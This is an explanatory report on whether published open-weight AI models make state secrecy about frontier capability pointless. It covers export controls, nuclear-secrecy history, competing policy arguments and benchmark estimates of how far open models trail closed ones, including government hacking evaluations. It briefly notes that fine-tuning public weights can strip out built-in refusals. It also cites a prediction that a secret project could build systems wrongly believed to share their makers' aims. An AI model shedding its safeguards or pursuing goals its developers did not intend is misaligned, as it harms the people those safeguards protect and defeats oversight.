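# Do open-weight AI models make state secrecy about frontier capability pointless?

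## What are open-weight models, and what would it mean for secrecy to be moot?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in China and Meta in the United States all release such models. The best of them are months behind the strongest models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to those models and keep the weights private. Governments have begun to treat the most capable models as a national-security concern and to restrict who may use them. But a state that hides its best model may be hiding capabilities that its rivals can soon download for free.

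### Weights, training and inference

A language model turns text into numbers, combines those numbers with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in the network, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The software that runs the model can't do anything useful without them.

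A model's weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The model predicts each next fragment in a vast body of text, and the developer's software compares the prediction with the actual fragment. The software then moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of fragments, the weights encode grammar, facts and considerable skill at tasks such as programming. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A large run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

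Inference means running the finished model. The weights stay fixed while the model takes in a user's text and produces its output one fragment at a time. The developer pays for training once, but inference costs money with every answer. Anyone who obtains the weights avoids the cost of training, which is why arguments about openness focus much more on the weights than on the program that runs them.

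Anyone with the weights can also train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, chosen set of data, for instance to make the model better at law or at following instructions. It costs little compared with the original training run because the weights are already good. It can also remove the refusals that a developer built in. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes this as cheap and easy once the weights are public. It adds that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

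Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer needs only the teacher's answers, so a closed model can be the teacher as long as it answers questions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. According to the same passage, distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself because it needs an existing teacher, but it can speed up the spread of existing frontier capabilities. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), together with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), accused China-based companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

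### Closed, open-weight and open-source

A closed model runs on the computers of its developer or a partner, and the weights stay there. Users send text and receive answers. The company can keep logs, refuse a request, ban a customer or withdraw the model. The publisher of an open-weight model gives up all of these powers over anyone who has a copy. A licence may forbid certain uses, but it can be hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

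Open-source is a stronger claim than open-weight. Others can inspect, rebuild and redistribute all of an open-source program, and for a model this seems to require the training data and training code as well as the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that people disagree about exactly which of a model's many parts a developer has to publish for it to count as open-source. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, distinguishes the weights after the first round of training, the weights after fine-tuning, and the weights of the reward model, which scores outputs by how well people would like them. A developer can publish any of these and keep the rest. Many releases advertised as "open" include the weights but leave out the data or parts of the code. These omissions matter more to someone who wants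 to build the next model than to someone who wants to use this one.

### The public floor and the margin

The public floor is the capability of the best model whose weights are public on a given date. A state's or company's margin is how far the best model it can use exceeds that floor, and the lag is the time the floor needs to reach that model's current capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's measurements, reports an average lag of four months since January 2026, or a margin of 8 points on its index of benchmark results. If progress sped up, a four-month lag would correspond to a larger margin.

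These definitions have two complications. First, capability has no single scale, so the floor is higher in some fields than in others. For offensive and defensive computer work, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. Second, the frontier includes the most capable models in existence, whether or not they have been released. Outsiders can test only the models they have access to, so a published lag can't show how far ahead a state with an unannounced model might be.

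### How states keep things secret

The oldest instrument of secrecy is classification. In the United States, most classification rests on an executive order. Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a reference work on the American system, explains that under such an order, information becomes classified only when an authorised official decides that it qualifies. The government must also own or control the information. That requirement fits AI awkwardly, because private companies built the leading models.

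Nuclear information is the exception to both conditions. In section 10 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress defined "restricted data" as all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, or the use of that material to produce power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely publish. Information that fits the definition is secret from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it, and so is called "born secret" or "born classified". The rule binds private inventors as well as government laboratories. Quist notes that a person could originate restricted data and then lack the clearance to possess it. Disclosing such data with intent to injure the United States was punishable by a fine, up to twenty years in prison or both, or, if the jury recommended it, by life imprisonment or death. Congress kept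 the rule when it replaced the statute in 1954, and the definition on the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page is nearly the same today. In 2001 the energy secretary applied the rule to privately generated work on separating isotopes with lasers. Quist knows of no other subject that American law treats this way, so the weights of an AI model are not secret until someone acts to make them so.

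In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued an export rule on AI chips and models that required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models out of the country. Companies could expect approval for a group of favoured countries and refusal for the rest. The rule did not cover open-weight models, as the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. According to the National Law Review, this is because American export regulations do not apply to software that has already been published. The rule did cover some models that a developer had derived from open weights by additional training, which amounts to controlling the capability added to a public model. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as defunct.

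Restricted release, which means offering a model only to approved users, has become the most active of these instruments. In 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly ordered Anthropic to cut off non-US citizens from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, the department lifted the controls on Fable 5, the one with more safeguards, after negotiations, while Mythos 5 stayed with vetted partners under strict terms. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the episode shut the models down for nineteen days. A June 2026 executive order also told an NSA-led group to design a process for developers to give the government access to new models up to thirty days before release, and the White House has said that it will not publish the details. Here secrecy covers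 the government's examination of the model, while the company keeps the weights.

### The argument that secrecy is moot

Secrecy about frontier capability would be moot if it made no practical difference to what others can do.

1. The weights of models near the frontier are public.
2. Nobody can reverse their publication.
3. The weights carry the capability: whoever holds them, and can run them, can do what the model does.
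4. So a state's secrecy can protect only its margin above the public floor.
5. That margin is too small, or lasts too short a time, to matter.
6. So secrecy about frontier capability is moot.

Defenders of secret AI programmes can accept the intermediate conclusion, that secrecy protects only the margin, and reply that the margin was all they ever wanted to protect. The dispute is over the further claim that the margin does not matter. That claim is partly about measurement and partly about use. A gap of four months might matter little to a company selling chatbots but a great deal to an intelligence service that needs to break into one network once, and benchmarks cannot show which comparison is the right one.

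The firmest part of the argument is that publication cannot be reversed. Copies of a released file sit on thousands of private machines, and Özcan and colleagues write that such models "come with no undo button". The US government faced the same problem with the hydrogen bomb. In 1979 it won an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned an article on how the weapon worked, then dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. The born-secret rule was as strong as an information law gets, but it could not retract what other people had already printed. Quist calls the case the only time the government went to court over restricted data against a private party that would not comply.

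Published weights cannot be recalled, so the capability available to the public will not fall. But the claim that near-frontier weights are public will hold only while developers keep publishing new ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the wide spread of open-weight models as inevitable. By mid-2026, however, Business Standard noted reports that China's commerce ministry had called in technology companies to discuss limits on exporting their best models. If releases stopped, the models already published would stay public, but the gap between them and the frontier would widen every month.

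The premise that weights carry the capability also holds only for those who can run them. A file of weights does nothing until somebody puts it on suitable chips, and a government with a hundred times as many chips can run a hundred times as many copies. Two holders of the same weights have the same model, but they may not have the same power to act.

### Four things a state might hide

A state might want to hide four separate things: that a capability exists, the weights of the model that has it, the method of making that model, and what the model finds when people use it. The numbered argument treats capability as a single secret that is either out or not. The atomic bomb shows that such secrets can last for different lengths of time. Few people, even in high government posts, knew the purpose of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, until 6 August 1945, when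 the weapon's existence became public. The method of making it remained secret, and Congress set out to guard that method the following year.

A state cannot hide the existence of a capability that an open-weight model already has, because anyone can test the model. Above that floor, a state can keep a capability secret as long as nobody notices its effects. This secrecy is valuable because a competitor who learns that something is possible also learns that it is worth the effort. But secrecy also leads to rumours. Business Standard reported talk that Mythos had broken high-grade encryption used by American intelligence agencies, while acknowledging that outsiders knew very little about what the model could do. A rival gets almost no reliable information from such rumours, though they may suggest where to look.

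Model weights are a file, and a thief who copies it has the model, so keeping them secret is a problem of computer security. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. Open-weight models make this protection pointless only for weights that are no better than what anyone can download. Theft of better weights would end their secrecy at once, even if nobody published them.

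The training method is a separate asset, because it can produce the next model as well as the present one. The nuclear case is again a useful comparison. In 1940, physicists in the United States voluntarily withheld a paper on how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Its results indicated that graphite, a form of carbon, would be an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that they split more uranium. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water to use instead. Quist thinks their programme might have gone quite differently had they seen the American result. Withholding it kept Germany on a worse path for years, even though both sides knew that uranium splits. A developer can publish a model's weights and still keep this kind of secret, because users can run the model without learning how it was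 trained. Distillation partly gets around such secrets by copying some of what a model can do, but it doesn't reveal the training method.

The numbered argument applies least well to secrets about what a model has found. A state could use a freely available model to discover a flaw in another country's network and tell no one. That secret would be worth keeping even if the state had no lead in capability. Public weights do weaken such a secret, because anyone else with the same model can look in the same place. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned Firefox security fixes that were published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. But a rival has to think of looking, and has to find the flaw before the network's owner repairs it or the first finder uses it.

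A discovery can also be made public while its details stay secret. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US policy on computer security, announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The agencies judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat. They did not name the systems concerned, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) pointed out. Days earlier Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on one family of encryption methods, after showing it to the government and to outside cryptographers, but it was unclear whether the official warning referred to that work. Even so, the announcement prompted Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company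 Cloudflare, to move the company's deadline for new encryption from 2029 to 2027, citing "new information", according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. Anyone collecting encrypted traffic to read later could also infer from the announcement that some of it might become readable, without knowing which cipher to attack.

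## Who argues that open weights defeat secrecy, and who disagrees?

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that published weights cannot be recalled. They disagree about whether the best models will stay close in capability to the public ones, and about which rivals a government should try to keep from getting the best models.

### Secrecy is futile because knowledge spreads

*Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, an essay in the online security law and policy journal Just Security, argues that American export controls can "buy time" but can no longer determine who leads. For most of a decade, according to the essay, Washington has tried to stay ahead by controlling access to a few chokepoints, such as advanced chips. This strategy assumes a single frontier with a manageable number of chokepoints. Chinese firms have undermined that assumption by releasing better and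 better open-weight models despite the chip controls. Developers around the world then adapt those models, and they have built more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

The essay also defines winning as supplying the models that others use. It argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never train a frontier model, so they will build on whatever open models they can get. The country that supplies those models will collect the revenue and influence technical standards and security. By that measure, a model kept secret in a government laboratory earns nothing, and a state that hid its lead could lose if everyone used a rival's weaker models.

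An older argument about science supports the same conclusion. Rival teams study the same natural world and make the same discoveries, so few scientific secrets last. The atomic bomb is the usual example, since the Soviet Union tested one four years after the United States. AI looks even harder to keep secret. *The classified frontier* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Exponential View, contrasts the billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of chips needed to make weights with the file copy needed to spread them. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative and armed guards carried the weights of the company's o3 model into Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked briefcases, because the supercomputer there has no connection to outside networks. Yet distillation lets a rival capture much of a model's value without obtaining its weights.

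Nuclear history gives mixed evidence on whether secrecy works. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the physicist Leo Szilard and the nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, attributes the Soviet Union's speed in building a bomb to immense espionage inside the Manhattan Project. If so, better security might have kept the secret longer. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* questions whether powerful technologies must spread. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, because the vast majority weighed the drawbacks and decided not to build them. That example does little to support secrecy about AI, though, because nuclear weapons are expensive to build and open-weight models are free to download.

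People who think secrecy is futile accept everything in the numbered argument about published weights, and they accept that a lead is temporary. But the Just Security essay argues that the margin doesn't matter because power comes from adoption, so its argument would still hold if the gap turned out to be larger than people thought. The essay also allows that controls still slow China down in fields such as chip-making equipment, and that uniquely sensitive military technologies need controls. It never discusses classified models, so a reader could agree with all of it and still want a secret programme for cyberattacks.

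The case would weaken if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, if the best closed models pulled further ahead and stayed there, or if wide use brought little influence. The essay concedes that downloads do not automatically become products or revenue.

### Secrecy is vital because the decisive systems are still to come

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks today's public models are a poor basis for judging the contest that matters. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he writes that stealing GPT-4, a leading model at the time, would not help the Chinese government much. He thinks theft becomes dangerous with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, which he thought might arrive around 2027. In his worst case, China steals a model that can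 itself do AI research and could put copies of it to work at once, eliminating any American lead.

Aschenbrenner worries even more about what he calls algorithmic secrets, techniques for training a better model on the same chips. He estimates that they improve efficiency by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly 3.2 times. At that rate, a developer with two years of unshared improvements would need a tenth of its rival's computing power for the same result, and one with four years would need a hundredth. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), gives a similar rate for language models from 2012 to 2023: the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Aschenbrenner compares the advantage from these secrets with that from American chip controls, which he thinks raise Chinese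 developers' costs perhaps threefold, and concludes that Washington is guarding the smaller advantage.

He argued that open models were good in 2024 because, until a couple of years earlier, researchers had published nearly everything, including the basic recipe of scaling up one kind of network on internet text and many of the refinements that made it cheaper. The leading companies have since stopped. He also expected that developers would soon run out of text to train on, and that whoever got past this "data wall" would do it with an invention as important as the language model itself. A rival without that invention would be stuck however many chips it had. So he predicted that open models would fall behind private ones as the old publications lost their value.

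Aschenbrenner argues that companies could keep such secrets. He points to trading firms such as Jane Street, which keep theirs even though an hour's conversation could give away a firm's whole advantage. He estimates that only dozens of people need to know the details of a given breakthrough, so a company could vet and watch them. He accepts that this would slow research down, but argues that a country is better off working at 90 per cent of its speed and keeping the results than working at full speed and losing everything. His historical example is the withheld measurement of graphite. Szilard had to badger the physicist Enrico Fermi, who lost his temper at the idea of not publishing, and Aschenbrenner writes that the wrong path "ultimately doomed" the German bomb project. Quist's verdict is more cautious and probably safer.

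Aschenbrenner accepts that whoever has a model's weights has its capability, but he denies that the lead will stay small or that a short lead would be enough. He argues that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make a very powerful system safe, while one or two months would mean a breakneck race.

The forecast of a widening gap is hard to reconcile with the four-month average lag that Epoch AI gives for 2026. But Aschenbrenner also predicted that American companies would leak their key breakthroughs within twelve to twenty-four months. He quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who assumes that China already collects the companies' research and code every night. If they are right, a small gap shows only that the companies failed to keep their secrets. Just Security gives a different account, in which Chinese engineers increasingly do the work themselves. Deciding between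 the two explanations would require evidence about where the methods came from, which benchmark scores don't provide. Proof that Chinese developers had invented the main techniques independently would greatly weaken Aschenbrenner's argument, as would an AI that automated research without speeding it up much.

Some opponents of secret projects think they are dangerous, not futile. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that a small group working in secret would most likely build superhuman systems that it wrongly believed shared its aims. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, tentatively concludes that merging the West's AGI efforts would be a mistake because it would concentrate power, even though a merged project might be easier to protect from spies. Neither objection would have much force if open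 weights had already made such projects pointless.

### Secrecy can protect particular margins against particular rivals

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also want to keep the most dangerous weights secret, but mainly from terrorists and small hostile states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call security that could keep out a superpower "implausible", and building it could take years of extreme effort. More than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance, so a full lockdown would drive away the people who created the American lead.

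Hendrycks and colleagues also think that hiding a project from a superpower is dangerous. Satellites would easily find a secret compound in the desert, and a rival that expected to face a monopoly on superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) would act first. It could hack the project, tamper with the training or, in the extreme, bomb the data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already holds between the AI superpowers. They would prefer some openness, with rivals inspecting each other's data centres so that nobody attacks one that only runs a chatbot.

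Terrorists are a different problem because threats don't reliably deter them. Where terrorism is the concern, Hendrycks and colleagues think publishing dangerous weights may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower. A government that steals weights has reasons to keep them secret, while published weights are permanently available to everyone. The researchers would forbid the release of any model with the skill of an expert virologist. They add that others can make a model more capable after its release, so a developer's earlier tests may understate what it will eventually be able to do.

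Hendrycks and colleagues accept that publication can't be reversed, but they see this as a reason for restraint and deny that near-frontier weights have to be public. They think the lead that secrecy can preserve depends on the rival. They advise superpowers to compete in chip production and drones instead of each trying to be the only state with capable AI, which comes close to conceding that a secret lead over another superpower can't last. But a terrorist group with no AI programme has only what is public, so any capability beyond that is out of its reach until somebody publishes it, leaks it or sells access to it.

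Hendrycks and colleagues would withhold technologies that help attackers more than defenders. They criticise a "hands-off" camp that wants American companies to keep publishing advanced weights because it believes AI favours defence. They reply that power and water systems can go years without software fixes, and that an engineered virus would spread faster than anyone could develop a cure. They concede that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend. If defenders began using AI to repair neglected systems faster than attackers could exploit them, the case for withholding hacking ability would weaken, though the argument about viruses would still hold.

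A state also has to choose which of its assets to guard. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer a method for deciding, though they take no view on which insights deserve protection. They extend RAND's five-level security scale from weights to methods and match each level to a class of attacker, so that a developer can pick an insight and an attacker and see what protection would be needed. A company might choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods. The lowest two levels are ordinary good practice, while the top two could involve isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel.

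Governments already handle most military technology in a similar way. Aschenbrenner compares AI secrets with the blueprints of the B-21 bomber, but much of the industry behind a bomber is private and fairly open, and the state guards only the design and a few key processes. A government could likewise use commercial models and hide only what it adds to them. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), by Philip Zelikow and colleagues at the Hoover Institution, proposes government work on possible hostile tools that goes beyond known company models and the training data companies have, in order to prevent strategic surprise.

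Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that organisations can rely on guarding only their few most valuable secrets, or "crown jewels", because the best insights are often short, widely useful and easy to pass on in conversation. The specialists they consulted rated leaks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker. This is also a problem for Aschenbrenner, whose plan depends on watching a few dozen people.

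It is also hard to know in advance which facts a rival needs. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin's summary of a dispute among American officials in the late 1940s over how much the government had already revealed about the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, thought the most advanced technical secrets were the ones worth guarding, while his opponents thought the general outline alone would save a rival a great deal of time. Selective secrecy about AI would be hard to defend if rivals regularly rebuilt a withheld capability after learning only that it existed.

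## How far behind the frontier are the best open-weight models?

On most measurements from 2026, the best open-weight model performed about as well as closed models released two to seven months earlier. On some private tests the lag was eight months or more. The lag varies partly because it differs between skills, but much of the variation comes from how people calculate it.

### Months and points

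On a chart with dates along the bottom and test scores up the side, the best closed model's score is a line that steps upward whenever a company launches a better one. An open-weight model is a dot below that line. Its lag is the horizontal distance back to the line, in months, and its margin is the vertical distance up to the line, in points.

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on 3 December 2026. He used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that scores AI models, because its scale stays the same over time. For each open model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November.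 By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. Claude Fable 5.2 then led the closed models with 368, 31 points ahead of Kimi.

The lag grows by one day every day and drops when somebody publishes a better open model. An average over all days is therefore longer than an average over release days, even with the same data.

A government that refused to run Chinese models would be limited to open-weight models about three months further behind the frontier than those available to everyone else. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on 3 December, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

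The lag is harder to measure because developers announce models before they publish the weights. The analyst firm RedMonk found in September 2026 that these delays were getting longer and that the reasons for them were shifting from safety reviews to business, according to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), from the Japanese technology site @IT. Raschka measures the lag to the day the weights are published, which is the right date for a question about secrecy because the model is closed until then.

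The gap can also shrink in points while it grows in months. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, put the average margin at only 0.5 percentage points in August 2024, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Yet DeepSeek-V3, the best open-weight model that December, matched a closed model that was 9.8 months old, the longest lag that yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found among 23 successive open-weight leaders. The two figures come from different tests, so the comparison is loose. A likely explanation is that companies spent much of 2024 making closed models cheaper and faster but not much smarter, and when the frontier is nearly flat, a few points can represent many months.

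By June 2026 the frontier was climbing so steeply that a short lag could leave a wide gap in scores. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's main index only 3.4 months after the first closed model reached that score, but Claude Fable 5 already had 60.

All these lags are backward-looking. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the discussion forum LessWrong, separates them from the forward-looking question of when open models will match today's best closed model. A state deciding whether to hide a new system needs that answer, but nobody has it until a matching open model arrives. The backward-looking lag is a reasonable guide while progress is steady, but it could be badly wrong after a sudden jump.

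### How Epoch AI gets its average

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, into one number for each model. Testers run different models on different benchmarks, and some benchmarks are much harder than others, so Epoch fits a statistical model that estimates the capability of every AI model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. The index has no natural unit. In the May 2026 edition, the original GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scores about 158.

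In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since the start of 2023, with a gap of about 7 points. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, which is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on 20 April with a score of 151.6, and three days later OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 Pro with 159.4.

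The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. To judge significance, its researchers drew random samples from all the benchmark scores, allowing repeats, and recalculated the index from each sample. If the open model beat the older closed one in at least 5 per cent of the samples, they treated it as having plausibly caught up. Under a stricter rule, which required the best estimate of the open model's index score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

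Converting the 8-point gap into time gives a similar estimate. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate at which 8 points take nearly seven months. The four-month figure is best treated as the low end of how long a secret capability would take to become public.

### What government testers found

Governments have compared open-weight and closed models most carefully on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models that were four to seven months older. When the institute tested open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

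The main test was 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking encryption. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background and little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

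AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on simulated computer networks without help. One of these networks has four sections and about twenty machines, and an attacker must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about twenty hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been at the frontier even when it was new.

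The lag was longer for sustained attacks than for short tasks. The institute gives the sustained attacks less weight because it has only a few test networks, and because a model that stalls may either lack hacking skill or have lost track of a long plan. The networks have no defenders who respond to an intruder, so they are easier to attack than well-guarded real ones.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined one of the same models across more skills. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. In hacking, it performed about as well as Opus 4.6 from February, which agrees with the British testers' result on their short tasks. Overall, it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore four months behind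 in hacking and six months behind overall.

CAISI combined the tests using item response theory, a method psychologists developed for scoring exams. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each question *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model answers correctly is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. CAISI scaled its chart so that each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of success by ten, which means a model 400 points stronger would answer the same question correctly about 91% of the time. CAISI fitted the overall scale to 15 benchmarks and 35 models.

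This formula assumes that a question which is hard for one model is hard for all of them. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which proposes splitting Epoch's index into four skills, gives an example where this kind of assumption fails. Most people get nearly everything right on a set of abstract visual puzzles and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite, so no single number can rank people and models correctly on both. Models can also differ from each other in this way. An open model that equals an older closed one on an index may be better at programming and worse at reading diagrams.

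Epoch AI has separately tested how well models reason about shapes and space, using 60 photographs from the assembly of three pieces of IKEA furniture. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and that open-weight models trailed by about seven months. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes a similar exercise, in which staff laid out the labelled parts of one piece of furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models at the time got about 40 per cent right.

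### Do benchmarks flatter open-weight models?

Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's programming ability lay roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The American testers at CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a test they wrote and have not published. PortBench gives a model a working command-line program to rewrite in another programming language, then checks the new version with hidden tests. The table shows some of CAISI's scores, in per cent.

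| Benchmark | Task | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks from known browser flaws | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
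| OTIS AIME 2025 | Hard secondary-school mathematics | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 points behind on the private one. A developer can train on a public benchmark's questions or very similar tasks, deliberately or by accident, which raises the score faster than the skill. Some gaps in the table may also be small simply because the tests are too easy. The mathematics and science tests no longer separate the leading models, which all score above 90 per cent, whereas ExploitBench is public but hard and still shows a wide gap. Difficulty may also explain some of the contrast between PortBench and SWE-bench Verified.

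*How far behind are open models* collected about 110 comparisons from 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, which is a better basis for an estimate than two benchmarks. It measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each score threshold, with thresholds at every 5 per cent on most benchmarks. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. In 2026 the lag was about four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

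Some of that difference may be an artefact of testing. To keep private questions from leaking, testers often run Chinese open-weight models on other companies' servers, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to one of the private benchmarks, which may have helped its closed models pass thresholds early. Closed models also have more chances of a lucky first pass if testers run more of them. The American testers avoided the hosting problem by running GLM-5.2 on their own servers and checking that they could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores. They still found the large gap on PortBench, so bad hosting can't fully explain it.

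Whether open models appear to have caught up with o1-preview can depend heavily on the test. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, used well-known reasoning benchmarks such as AIME, a mathematics competition, and dated the catch-up to May 2025, with an updated DeepSeek-R1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used WeirdML, a private set of unusual machine-learning problems, and found that neither that DeepSeek model nor any other open-weight model had caught up eleven months after o1-preview came out.

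Developers' own scores are the least reliable guide. In August 2026 Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), that score beat those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the leading closed models in the comparison. On that test there was no lag. Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag is for the same model but combines several hacking benchmarks. Both results can be true, because finding a known flaw is only one part of an attack. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored below the same two models on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a flaw into a working attack.

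Users' preferences don't settle the matter either. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that Kimi K3 went straight to the top of Arena's popular coding leaderboard when Moonshot launched it in July 2026. It also outscored Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, yet they write that their firm still prefers Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to the limits of benchmarks. @IT notes that RedMonk's comparison ranked Kimi K3 third on SWE-bench Verified but tenth on the Vals Index, which uses more practical tasks.

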